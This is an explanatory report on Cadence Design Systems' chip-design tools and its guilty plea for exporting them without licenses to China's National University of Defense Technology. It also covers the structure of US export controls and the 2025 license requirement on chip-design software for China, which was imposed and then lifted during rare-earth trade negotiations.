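# Cadence Design Systems, chip-design software and US export controls on China

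## What Cadence sells and which export rules apply to it

Cadence Design Systems, of San Jose, California, sells electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which are the software, hardware and services engineers use to design, simulate and check computer chips before manufacture. Customers use them to design chips for phones, cars, medical equipment, data centers and supercomputers, according to the Department of Justice's *Information* (2025), the criminal charge against the company. Cadence sells to Chinese customers through a subsidiary in Shanghai. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate US export controls by supplying a Chinese military university.

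Cadence's revenue in 2025 was $5.297 billion, including $680 million (13%) from customers in China, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US securities regulators. Revenue kept growing in the first half of 2026, reaching $3.059 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q*. The purchase in February of an engineering-software business from the Swedish group Hexagon contributed to that total. Cadence expects revenue of about $6.4 billion for all of 2026, according to its October earnings release, *Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, reposted by Design & Reuse.

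Two other firms, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, sell a comparably broad range of tools. Synopsys is larger than Cadence and expects revenue of about $9.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, though that total includes Ansys, an engineering-simulation company it bought (Synopsys, 2026). Siemens EDA is a unit of the German industrial group Siemens. Cadence also names six emerging Chinese firms among its competitors.

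### From specification to foundry file

Engineers once drew chips by hand. Intel's first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a digital circuit), and draftsmen cut its layout from sheets of film. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. Drawing it by hand at one transistor per second, without stopping, would take roughly 2,500 years. With electronic design automation (EDA) tools, engineers describe what a circuit should do, and computers do most of the drawing and much of the checking for mistakes.

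Suppose a fabless company, one that designs chips but owns no factory, wants to build an AI processor. It first writes a specification covering how fast the chip must run, how much power it may draw, and which memory it must connect to. Engineers then turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code looks like an ordinary program, but it describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. A single line that adds two 32-bit numbers represents roughly a thousand transistors.

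The team has to find errors in this code early, because a mistake discovered after manufacture can mean making the chip again. Cadence's Xcelium software simulates the design on test inputs and checks the results against the specification. Simulation can cover only a sample of cases, because two 64-bit inputs have more possible combinations than any computer could try. Engineers therefore also use a second program, Jasper, which proves mathematically that a chosen property holds for every input, such as that two units never write to the same memory cell at once.

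Simulating a whole processor is also very slow. A chip with a two-gigahertz clock ticks two billion times a second. Software might plausibly simulate a large design at a thousand ticks per second, so one second of the chip's work would take more than three weeks to simulate. Cadence therefore sells emulators, called Palladium, which are large machines that imitate an unfinished chip design so that engineers can test it. An emulator running at about a million ticks per second does the same work in a little over half an hour. A sister product, Protium, copies the design onto field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal wiring the user can reset, so that programmers can write software for the new chip months before it exists. Cadence's *14% Revenue Growth and ~45% Non-GAAP Operating Margin for 2025* reports that seven of its ten largest customers for this hardware had bought both current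 models, the Palladium Z3 and the Protium X3. These machines could already handle designs of a trillion transistors in late 2025, according to Statementdog's *益華電腦 (CDNS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, an investor site's Chinese-language summary of a Cadence earnings call.

Once the code works correctly, a synthesis program (Cadence's is called Genus) translates it into a network of logic gates. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are small circuits already designed for a particular factory's process. Innovus, Cadence's main program for digital layout, then places each cell on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Every choice trades speed against power and area. Moving two cells closer together may shorten one wire and lengthen fifty others, and the program tries far more arrangements than a team of people could. Engineers still do some work by hand on analog circuits,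 such as those that send signals off the chip, shaping individual transistors in Virtuoso, which Cadence describes as the industry standard for such work.

Before the design leaves the company it goes through a set of final checks, which engineers call signoff:

- Design rule checking compares every shape in the layout with the factory's limits, such as the smallest gap it can print between two wires.
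- Layout-versus-schematic checking confirms that the drawn circuit is the circuit the engineers meant to build.
- Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to see whether signals arrive before the next clock tick.
- Power analysis looks for places where the chip would draw too much current or receive too little.

Innovus and Virtuoso include tools for this stage. The checks depend on a process design kit from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. The kit contains data describing what the foundry's production line can make. Cadence works with foundries on these kits so that its tools meet their signoff requirements. The foundry finally receives a file, usually in a format called GDSII or its successor OASIS, that lists the shapes on every layer of the chip. It uses this file to prepare the masks that print the circuit on silicon.

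### What Cadence delivers and what it can withhold

Cadence's export case involved software, emulators and design IP. These products are delivered in different ways, which affects how far the vendor, or a government acting through it, can cut a customer off.

Customers mostly download the software and pay for a fixed term, generally two to three years, with updates included. To run it they need a license key, a code from the vendor that unlocks the program. The vendor can therefore cut off a customer remotely by withholding new keys and updates. Between 2016 and 2021, three companies downloaded Cadence software after the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred them from receiving it without an export license. They never received keys for most of what they downloaded, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, but BIS still treated the downloads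 as illegal exports. Cadence sells a small share of its software under perpetual licenses, which do not expire but carry no right to new technology.

An emulator is harder to deliver and harder to take back. Cadence sells or leases the machines, and customers can also use them remotely through a data center that Cadence manages. Remote use gives Cadence the most control, because it can close the account. Engineers have to visit to install and repair a machine on the customer's premises, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded in the case of Cadence's Chinese sales, so Cadence can refuse to service or move it. But the customer still has the machine, and the refusal affects them only when something breaks or needs changing. The visits also matter for compliance, because a technician sees where the machine is and who is using it.

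Design IP consists of ready-made circuit blocks that a chip designer licenses instead of designing. An AI processor, for example, needs a connection to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside it, and a PCI Express link to the rest of the server. Both connections follow published standards, and a designer gains little by creating its own circuits for them. Cadence generally licenses each block for use in specific designs, and sometimes also collects a royalty on every chip sold. The contract sets the limit to specific designs, but once the customer has the files and has built them into a layout, Cadence has little practical means of recalling them. It can withhold technical help and the next version, which the customer will want when it moves to a new manufacturing process.

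If Cadence alone refuses to supply a customer, the customer's project does not necessarily stop. Many Cadence customers also use other companies' tools and circuit blocks, and a customer with time to retrain its engineers could switch to Synopsys or Siemens EDA. Government controls can prevent that switch by binding all the American suppliers at once.

### Controls by item and by customer

BIS writes and enforces the US rules for these products, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover civilian goods, software and technology as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. They apply when an American product leaves the United States and continue to apply when it moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. The EAR can require a license to sell a chip-design tool because of what the tool is or who is buying it.

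An item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code, determines which item-based controls apply to it. Most of the products in the Cadence case had one of three ECCNs, all beginning with 3, for electronics. The emulators fell under 3B991, where B stands for test and production equipment. The software fell under 3D991, where D stands for software. The design IP fell under 3E991, where E stands for technology, which in the EAR includes the information needed to develop or produce something. Other software had no ECCN and was classified as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on its control list.

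BIS controls items under these three codes only for "anti-terrorism reasons". The label sounds severe, but the controls are among the lightest on the list: they require a license for a handful of destinations, Iran and North Korea among them, and China is not one of the handful. EAR99 items are freer still. An ordinary Chinese company could therefore buy a Palladium emulator, or the software to design a processor, without anyone applying to Washington. (BIS has put stricter controls on some software for the most advanced chips.)

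BIS controls exports by customer through the Entity List, which names organizations that it has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. China's National University of Defense Technology, the military university in the Cadence case, has been on the list since February 18, 2015. From that date, every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, needed a license before it could go to the university. Cadence could thus ship an emulator to one buyer without a license but would commit a violation by shipping the same emulator without a license to a listed buyer in the same Chinese city.

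Another customer rule, Section 744.21 of the EAR, restricts sales to military end users in China, whether or not BIS has listed them by name. In 2020, BIS expanded the rule to cover more items, including chip-design tools. BIS also extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed parties. That extension took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS suspended it that November for one year. When Cadence filed its report for mid-2026, the suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026 unless BIS extended it.

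Controls based on the customer are attractive because they let ordinary trade continue, but they leave much of the enforcement to the seller. Cadence can classify a machine once, under a code such as 3B991, and apply that classification to every unit it makes, but it has to identify the customer for each account, and the customer may have reasons to conceal its identity. A buyer that orders under a name not on the list will pass a check that only compares names.

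### Knowledge and the is-informed letter

The EAR deal with this problem partly by defining "knowledge" broadly. A seller has knowledge of a circumstance if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids them. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is a front for a listed organization, and therefore decides not to ask, may already have knowledge in the legal sense. Phrases such as "reason to know" carry the same meaning.

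What the government must prove about a company's knowledge depends on the charge. For the sales to the university, the Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had reason to know who the real customer was. For the downloads by the three barred companies, it used a provision that requires only an unlicensed export, and did not allege knowledge. A criminal case requires more proof. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence lists four elements of a criminal violation: the defendant exported an item subject to the EAR or helped to do so, the export required a license, the defendant failed to obtain one, and it acted "knowingly and willfully". In American law, "willfully" generally means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful. Knowledge also matters after a sale, because General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to transfer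 or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. This is a considerable restriction for machines that depend on visits from the vendor's engineers.

BIS can also impose license requirements on particular companies without publishing a rule or taking public comment. Several provisions of the EAR allow it to tell a company, usually in an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports now need a license because they risk ending up in a forbidden use or with a forbidden user. The requirement takes effect when BIS notifies the company, and BIS can withdraw it in the same way.

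Such a letter can require a license for a product that doesn't need one under the item controls, and for sales to customers that aren't on any list. BIS used these letters in May 2025 to require licenses for chip-design software going to China, and withdrew the requirement 40 days later. BIS can act quickly this way, but a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to write to each competitor separately to keep business from shifting between them. Outsiders may learn of the requirement only when a recipient discloses it, as Cadence did in its reports to investors.

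## The sales to China's National University of Defense Technology and the guilty plea

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) operates under China's Central Military Commission and has its main campus in Changsha, Hunan province. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believe support simulations of nuclear explosions and other military work. Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary, Cadence China, kept supplying the university without a license until September 2020, under the customer name Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

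The fullest accounts of these sales are the Statement of Facts in the Department of Justice's plea agreement with Cadence and the Bureau of Industry and Security's order settling its own case, both from July 2025. Cadence admitted the conduct described in both, so the main facts are not in dispute. But both are settlement documents, and Cadence has promised not to contradict the Statement of Facts in public. The documents identify employees only by number or job title.

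### One customer under two names

CSCC had been a Cadence customer since at least 2002, well before NUDT's 2015 Entity List designation, but its name later became useful for getting around that designation. Cadence's customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. The similarly named 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. BIS did not add CSCC's name to the Entity List until June 2022.

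Staff in China knew about the listing from the day it took effect, when Cadence's export control officer emailed employees that sales to NUDT would now need licenses. In May 2015, according to the Department of Justice, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, the account's salesperson told a NUDT professor that future projects could go under CSCC's name or any other, and the professor replied that they could continue as CSCC. In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that mentioned the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC and resend it without the reference.

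The concealment was far from thorough. Employees sent license keys for CSCC's software to NUDT email addresses. In July 2015, the salesperson emailed a NUDT professor prices for tools with a total list price of more than $3.7 million. That December, an invitation to a NUDT manager bounced, and the vice president who had sent it forwarded the error message with a note that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected". Contracts from 2017 and 2018 named NUDT or its procurement center as the buyer.

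Cadence China delivered and installed the emulators on the NUDT campus, at addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that one technician had described the site as a "military based campus". Another explained that the people there had no email or internet access because of strict military rules.

### What the university received

The two agencies counted 56 illegal exports to NUDT, worth $45,305,317.41. (The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, a press release, gives 59, but the plea agreement and the criminal charge both give 56.)

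| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $21.96 million | 48% |
| Hardware, lent | 22 | $9.93 million | 22% |
| Design IP | 7 | $10.79 million | 24% |
| Software, sold | 17 | $2.63 million | 6% |
| Total | 56 | $45.31 million | 100% |

Hardware sales and loans made up about 70% of the value. The loans included a little software, and one of the seven design IP transactions, worth $300,000, was only an attempted export.

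The trade grew quickly toward the end. The dated entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's schedule of violations add up to $1.5 million for 2015, $12.3 million for 2019 and $18.5 million for the first nine months of 2020. About two-thirds of the trade by value took place in the last 21 months, and a thorough review of the account at the end of 2018 could have prevented most of it.

The documents do not identify the chips that NUDT designed with these tools, but they give some idea of how advanced the work was. In a 2019 review of the account, Cadence China's sales team promised strong support for a "7nm project", a chip for a manufacturing process that was then close to the most advanced in production. The team also assigned Cadence contacts to 15 key people at CSCC.

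### Who knew what

Until 2019, Cadence had a single export control officer. The officer trained sales staff in China to report warning signs, such as a customer with military ties or an address at a prohibited destination. The salesperson on the CSCC account and two of that person's managers received this training but did not report what they knew, and some of them hid it from compliance staff.

The salesperson had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. According to the Department of Justice, commissions that may have come from CSCC sales made up almost half of that person's total pay in 2020, compared with between 0.47% and 1.44% for the three managers higher up. Those commissions therefore do little to explain the managers' conduct. The managers may have cared more about keeping a large customer, which sales staff called a "key account".

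Some of the information did reach people outside China. In March 2016, one of those managers, a regional sales director, prepared a presentation explaining that the US government had "embargoed" NUDT and other supercomputer centers over the TianHe machines. She was to present it at a meeting in which the vice president for sales in the Asia-Pacific region took part. Five months later, a vice president in charge of that region, apparently the same person, complained to a senior vice president that Cadence was losing business because it had stopped shipping hardware to CSCC over an unpaid bill. He described CSCC as the chip designer for TianHe. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, he told a senior vice president in June 2017 that CSCC was "the design arm" of the supercomputer's maker, and the senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs."

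These emails do not prove that senior managers knew CSCC was NUDT. But BIS had publicly cited the TianHe machines as its reason for listing the university, so anyone who knew that had good grounds to ask who CSCC was.

In April 2020, a finance vice president at Cadence asked for CSCC's accounts before approving another sale on credit. A credit manager answered that Cadence had been reviewing the customer's credit since 2011 and had never obtained any financial information. Staff could find nothing about the company in English or Chinese, or in the commercial credit databases they had checked. The finance staff treated this as a credit risk rather than a reason to ask whether the customer existed, and the vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence China then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

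Cadence made one compliance inquiry during these years. In January 2019, it asked the customer itself, CSCC, for a letter confirming that the sales involved no prohibited user or use.

### From CSCC to Phytium

The 2020 expansion of the military end-user rule led Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained contacts with NUDT email addresses and evidence of hardware installed on the campus. Cadence ended the account around September 10, 2020.

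Early the next month, the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive, listed other American companies that were still selling to CSCC, and wrote that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng". Feiteng is the Chinese name of Phytium, a fabless processor company that supplied chips for the TianHe supercomputers. Other senior executives received a translation of the message. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium, which did not have to pay for them.

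Cadence had first confirmed that Phytium was legally separate from NUDT and obtained addresses with no apparent connection to the university. Phytium also signed an assurance that its products would not support military items and that it would not let anyone from a listed organization use the tools. But staff regarded CSCC and Phytium as one customer. In November 2020, a deputy general counsel asked whether trouble over CSCC's borrowed machines could affect revenue from a new hardware deal, and acknowledged that CSCC and Phytium were "related with respect to all these transactions". Around the turn of the year, a materials manager prepared separate audit letters for what the manager called "the same customer" and sent both to one NUDT professor.

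By October 2020, Cadence knew that the tools had gone to the National University of Defense Technology, but it still transferred the software and design IP to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. Better checks on Phytium would not have made the transfer legal, because General Prohibition Ten applies to an illegally exported item regardless of who receives it next.

BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records in February 2021. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, before it had moved any hardware, and BIS put Phytium on the Entity List on April 8.

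On November 2, 2021, almost 14 months after Cadence closed CSCC's account, BIS sent Cadence an is-informed letter stating that CSCC posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for NUDT. BIS added CSCC to the public list, as an alias of NUDT, nearly eight months later, on June 28, 2022. Before then, another American supplier checking the list would not have found the name.

### Sixty-one violations and one crime

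BIS charged Cadence with 61 violations. Besides the 56 exports, it counted the transfer of software and design IP to Phytium as one violation and the attempted transfer of hardware as another. The last three were for downloads by companies already on the Entity List:

- Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, downloaded software between October 2016 and August 2018.
- Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, did so between May 2019 and April 2021.
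- SMIC, China's largest foundry, did so between April and December 2021.

Cadence had procedures for cutting off newly listed customers, but gaps in its systems still let those customers download software. They had no license keys for most of it, which limited the harm. BIS counted each company's downloads as a single violation, however many files the company downloaded.

The Department of Justice brought one charge, conspiracy to violate export controls between February 2015 and April 2021. The department and BIS relied on largely the same facts but had to meet different standards. The shared staff and the installations on the campus were enough to support BIS's allegation that Cadence China had "reason to know" who CSCC was. The officer's February 2015 email and the 2016 presentation help meet the criminal standard of a knowing and willful violation, because they show that employees knew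 sales to NUDT required a license. The instructions about names and the recalled email show that some employees were hiding the connection. The finance staff's failure to follow up on a customer with no public record would be much weaker evidence of a crime.

Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* points out that Cadence itself agreed to plead guilty, although the employees who hid the link from its compliance department worked mainly for its Chinese subsidiary. In the plea agreement, Cadence accepted responsibility for what its employees and subsidiary had done. Headquarters was also more directly involved in the Phytium transfer, which took place after its lawyers had discovered the connection with NUDT.

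### How the penalty reached $140.6 million

Federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime. The parties agreed to treat the full value of the 56 exports as the gain. This measure was broad because it counted revenue instead of profit and included the market value of machines that Cadence had only lent. The Department of Justice then reduced the maximum by 20% and gave Cadence credit for part of what it would pay BIS.

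| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreed gain | $45.31 million |
| Maximum fine, twice the gain | $90.61 million |
| Fine after the 20% reduction | $72.49 million |
| Fine after a credit of $24.83 million | $47.66 million |
| Plus forfeiture of the proceeds | $45.31 million |
| Plus cash payment to BIS | $47.66 million |
| Total paid | $140.6 million |

BIS announced its own penalty of $95.3 million in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). It suspended half of that amount on condition that Cadence pay the criminal penalty, and agreed to credit the criminal payment against its own penalty. The credits from the two agencies total $72.49 million, equal to the criminal fine. Cadence therefore paid the same total as if it had paid the BIS penalty in full, forfeited the proceeds and owed no criminal fine.

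The total was about three times the value of the exports, but less than 3% of Cadence's 2025 revenue and about a fifth of what the company earned from China that year. The penalty removes any profit from the sales, but Cadence is large enough to absorb it easily.

Cadence received the 20% reduction for cooperating and improving its compliance program. It had given investigators important documents, including ones that hurt its case, and had brought an employee from abroad to the United States for an interview. It did not receive full credit because it had failed to seek out certain employee communications or arrange interviews with some staff in China. It also received no credit for reporting itself, because it did not come forward in time after discovering the connection in September 2020, about five months before the BIS subpoena.

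### Probation, audits and the court

The settlement came weeks after BIS lifted its broader restriction on chip-design software for China. According to DLA Piper (2025), it included the first corporate guilty plea that the Justice Department had coordinated with BIS since revising its enforcement policy in March 2024.

The plea agreement provides for three years of probation, starting on the day of sentencing. Cadence must report on its compliance program to the Department of Justice at least once a year during probation, and the department can extend the term by up to a year if Cadence knowingly breaks the agreement. Prosecutors decided that an independent monitor to check the company's compliance was unnecessary because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff, expanded its training and improved its customer screening, and had agreed to the reports.

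BIS requires two internal audits of Cadence's export controls and its oversight of Cadence China. The first covers the year starting September 1, 2025, with a report due by March 1, 2027. The second covers the following year, with a report due by March 1, 2028. BIS made compliance with these terms a condition of every export license that Cadence holds or seeks.

Cadence acknowledged the violations in a securities filing on the day of the settlement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cadence settles with US government over export violation, agreeing to $140.6M penalty* (2025). The plea agreement still needed a federal judge's approval. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), last updated on September 12, 2025, describes Cadence only as having agreed to plead guilty. Cadence paid the full $140.6 million during its 2025 fiscal year, according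 to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts. The payment does not show that the court has sentenced Cadence, because the agreement required the company to pay the criminal penalty within ten business days of signing.

The agreement protects only Cadence and its affiliates from further charges over this conduct. Prosecutors can still charge individuals, though the four employees whose roles the Department of Justice describes in most detail all lived in Asia, three of them in China. Cadence dismissed the sales director who had ordered the weekly email recalled in February 2021, the month of the subpoena. It kept the salesperson on the CSCC account until September 2024.

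## The 2025 license requirement on chip-design software for China

On May 23, 2025, two months before Cadence agreed to plead guilty, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter. The letter required Cadence to get a license to export, re-export or transfer software and technology under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. Before the letter, ordinary Chinese companies could buy the same software and design IP without a license.

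### From named customers to a whole country

BIS imposed the requirement because it had concluded that too many of these products might end up serving China's armed forces, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), a law firm's alert that draws on Cadence's public filing. The military end-user rule in the EAR lets BIS impose a license requirement by letter when it finds such a risk. Sellers normally apply that rule one customer at a time, asking whether a particular buyer works for the armed forces. The letter instead required a license for any customer in China, including a Shanghai company designing chips for washing machines or the Chinese office of a Western firm.

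Kirkland & Ellis called this a novel use of the is-informed letter, which BIS had traditionally used to restrict sales to specific entities or destinations. However, BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia AI chips for the whole of China, two in 2022 and the slower H20 in April 2025. Those letters covered a few AI processors, while the May letters covered general tools that engineers use to design chips of every kind. Until then, BIS had kept its stricter software controls for narrow cases, such as tools for the newest type of transistor.

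### How the vendors cut off their customers

Siemens EDA also received its letter on May 23. Synopsys, the largest of the three vendors, received one on May 29. The Financial Times report *Donald Trump orders US chip software suppliers to stop selling to China* made the restrictions public on May 28. Cadence's shares fell 10.7% that day and Synopsys's fell 9.6%. The three vendors held about 80% of China's EDA market, and in their 2024 fiscal years Synopsys had earned almost $1 billion there and Cadence $550 million. According to Capital Brief's *US orders chip design software companies to stop Chinese sales*, the Commerce Department would not discuss the letters but told the Financial Times that it was "reviewing exports of strategic significance to China".

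Synopsys published its quarterly results on the same day. It assumed in its forecasts that export controls would not change further, and its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that the company had received no notice from BIS. The letter arrived the next day, and Synopsys suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the full year. Its shares fell another 1.6%, bringing the two-day loss to more than 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Cadence called the new requirements "complex" but did not change its forecasts, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

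Because the letters were staggered, Chinese customers briefly lost access to some suppliers before others. Caixin Global (2025) reported that on May 29, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Siemens's program for final checks, but could still download Synopsys's tools. Synopsys told staff in China on May 30 that its "initial interpretation" of the restrictions was a broad ban on selling its products and services there. It blocked deliveries and stopped taking new orders, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*, another account of the message, adds that the company also shut Chinese clients out of its online support portal and applied the ban to people working in China for international companies.

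Siemens's chip-design software business had to comply even though its parent company is German, because the US Export Administration Regulations cover the product regardless of who owns the seller. The business grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017, and belongs to a software division based in Plano, Texas.

Programs that Chinese customers had already installed kept working, but Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters barred updates, patches and other services for them. Cadence's software licenses usually run two to three years, so if renewals were spread evenly, only about 4% to 5% would have come due in 40 days. The letters therefore hurt customers most if they were about to start a new design, needed a fix from the vendor, or had a contract close to expiry, although a two-year ban would have affected nearly all customers.

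By mid-June Synopsys had resumed some sales in China. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that these covered non-core hardware and intellectual property (IP), while the main design tools stayed suspended. The hardware sales are easy to explain, because emulators fall under a third code, 3B991, which Cadence did not mention when describing its letter. It is less clear why some IP sales resumed, since Cadence's design IP fell under 3E991. Synopsys may have concluded that some of its circuit blocks were classified differently.

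### The exchange for rare earths

The letters arrived during a trade dispute. In April 2025, after the US imposed steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and many other machines. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, and some car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva on May 12. American officials expected the truce to restore supplies, but China was slow to approve exports.

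*US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), a note from the policy research firm Trivium China, describes the software ban as a response to those delays, which Washington believed violated the spirit of the Geneva agreement. China's Ministry of Commerce, by contrast, said on June 2 that the halt in EDA sales was one of several American measures that undermined the agreement.

Negotiators met again in London on June 9 and 10 and announced a framework for carrying out the truce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters there that the United States had imposed a number of measures when rare earths were not arriving, and that these should now be lifted in a balanced way. BIS kept the software letters in force for three more weeks while the two sides settled the details.

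On July 2, BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that the requirements no longer applied, 40 days after the first letters and 34 days after the one to Synopsys. Siemens had restored full access to its software by the next day, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025), issued for the company's software division. Synopsys and Cadence were still reconnecting customers. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, reported the companies' announcements on July 4 in *Key chip firms say US export ban lifted* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025).

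The withdrawal was not retroactive. BIS released a fourth company on the same day, and that company published its letter. In it, BIS told the company to keep records of its shipments, including those made while the requirement was in force. If the vendors' letters had the same terms, a sale made without a license in June 2025 could still lead to a penalty.

### Military risk or negotiating tactic

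That fourth company was Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline operator that exports ethane, a gas used to make plastics. In May, BIS had told Enterprise that it needed a license for certain shipments if any party was in China or was a Chinese military end user, the same condition it had set for Cadence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* connects all four withdrawals with the June agreement between the two governments. Ethane and chip-design software have little in common militarily, but Chinese industry buys a great deal of both from American suppliers, which makes them useful to withhold in a negotiation.

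Lutnick's remark in London is even stronger evidence, because he ran the department that had sent the letters. The timing also fits, since BIS imposed the requirement when rare-earth approvals stalled and dropped it once a deal was in place, without announcing that the military risk had changed. Kirkland & Ellis had interpreted the letters in June as part of an effort to gain leverage over rare earths, and said BIS might retract them if relations improved.

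The military reason was not empty, however. By May 2025, BIS had been investigating Cadence for more than four years and knew that a military university had bought its tools under another name. A license requirement for the whole country would have caught those sales whatever the customer called itself. The letters fit that purpose only partly, though. Most of what the university received, by value, was emulators and other hardware, and Cadence's letter did not list their code. (An emulator does need software to run, so the letter would have made new machines harder to use.)

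BIS could use this power only if it found an unacceptable military risk, so its letters would have cited one whether officials wanted a bargaining chip or feared another hidden military buyer. The timing is therefore better evidence of the motive than the letters' wording, and it suggests that BIS imposed and lifted the restriction mainly as a negotiating tactic. Concern about military use may still have helped BIS decide to restrict chip-design software in particular.

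### What the restriction cost

Cadence lost little. John Wall, its chief financial officer, attributed this to strong sales elsewhere, which "more than offset" the restrictions, according to Cadence's *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025). The company raised its forecast for the year. Its reported percentages give an approximate picture of its sales in China:

| Period | Total revenue | Share from China | Revenue from China |
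|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $1,061 million | 12% | about $127 million |
| January–March 2025 | $1,242 million | 11% | about $137 million |
| April–June 2025 | $1,275 million | 9% | about $115 million |
| July–December 2025 | $2,779 million | about 15% | about $430 million |

The last row subtracts the first half of the year from the annual totals. Revenue from China fell by roughly $22 million in the quarter that contained most of the ban, then recovered, and the full year ended almost 25% above 2024. In July, Wall had said only that it was hard to see how China would not "increase a little bit", according to Cadence's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Delayed orders probably account for part of the rebound. Customers who feared another cutoff also had a reason to buy early.

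Synopsys fared worse, though the ban was only one of several reasons. Its revenue from China had already dropped 29% from a year earlier in the quarter before its letter arrived, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*. In the next quarter, which ended on July 31, its design IP revenue fell 7.7% to $428 million. That was about $120 million less than analysts had expected, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025*. On a call with investors in September, Synopsys blamed export restrictions that had "disrupted design starts in China", trouble at a major foundry customer, and mistakes in its own product plans. Its shares fell nearly 35% the next day, Reuters (2025) reported, far more than they had lost when the letters became public.

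Design IP is especially exposed to this kind of interruption because customers license it for each design. Postponing a project postpones the sale, whereas a customer with a three-year software contract keeps paying. Chinese customers hesitated to sign multi-year agreements even after sales had resumed, according to Futurum Group. Investors in China also doubted the reliability of American suppliers and bid up the shares of domestic EDA firms as soon as news of the license requirement broke, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* reported.

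### The October threat and the affiliates rule

Software became an issue again that autumn. The affiliates rule, which extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, took effect on September 29, 2025. Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. President Trump responded on October 10 by threatening an additional 100% tariff and, from November 1, export controls on "any and all critical software". He did not define the term, which could have covered far more than chip-design tools. The threat lapsed after he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States did the same with the affiliates rule.

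That rule had been in force for six weeks. It matters to EDA vendors because checking customers' names against the Entity List is no longer enough. Selling to a chip designer half-owned by Huawei would require a license even if the designer itself is not listed, so Cadence would have to establish who owns each of its Chinese customers. Unlike the May letters, the rule is public and binds every exporter.

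In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months, to January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will then return. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) places the extension within the wider truce. China matched it by suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months from November 10, and its commerce ministry tied this to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

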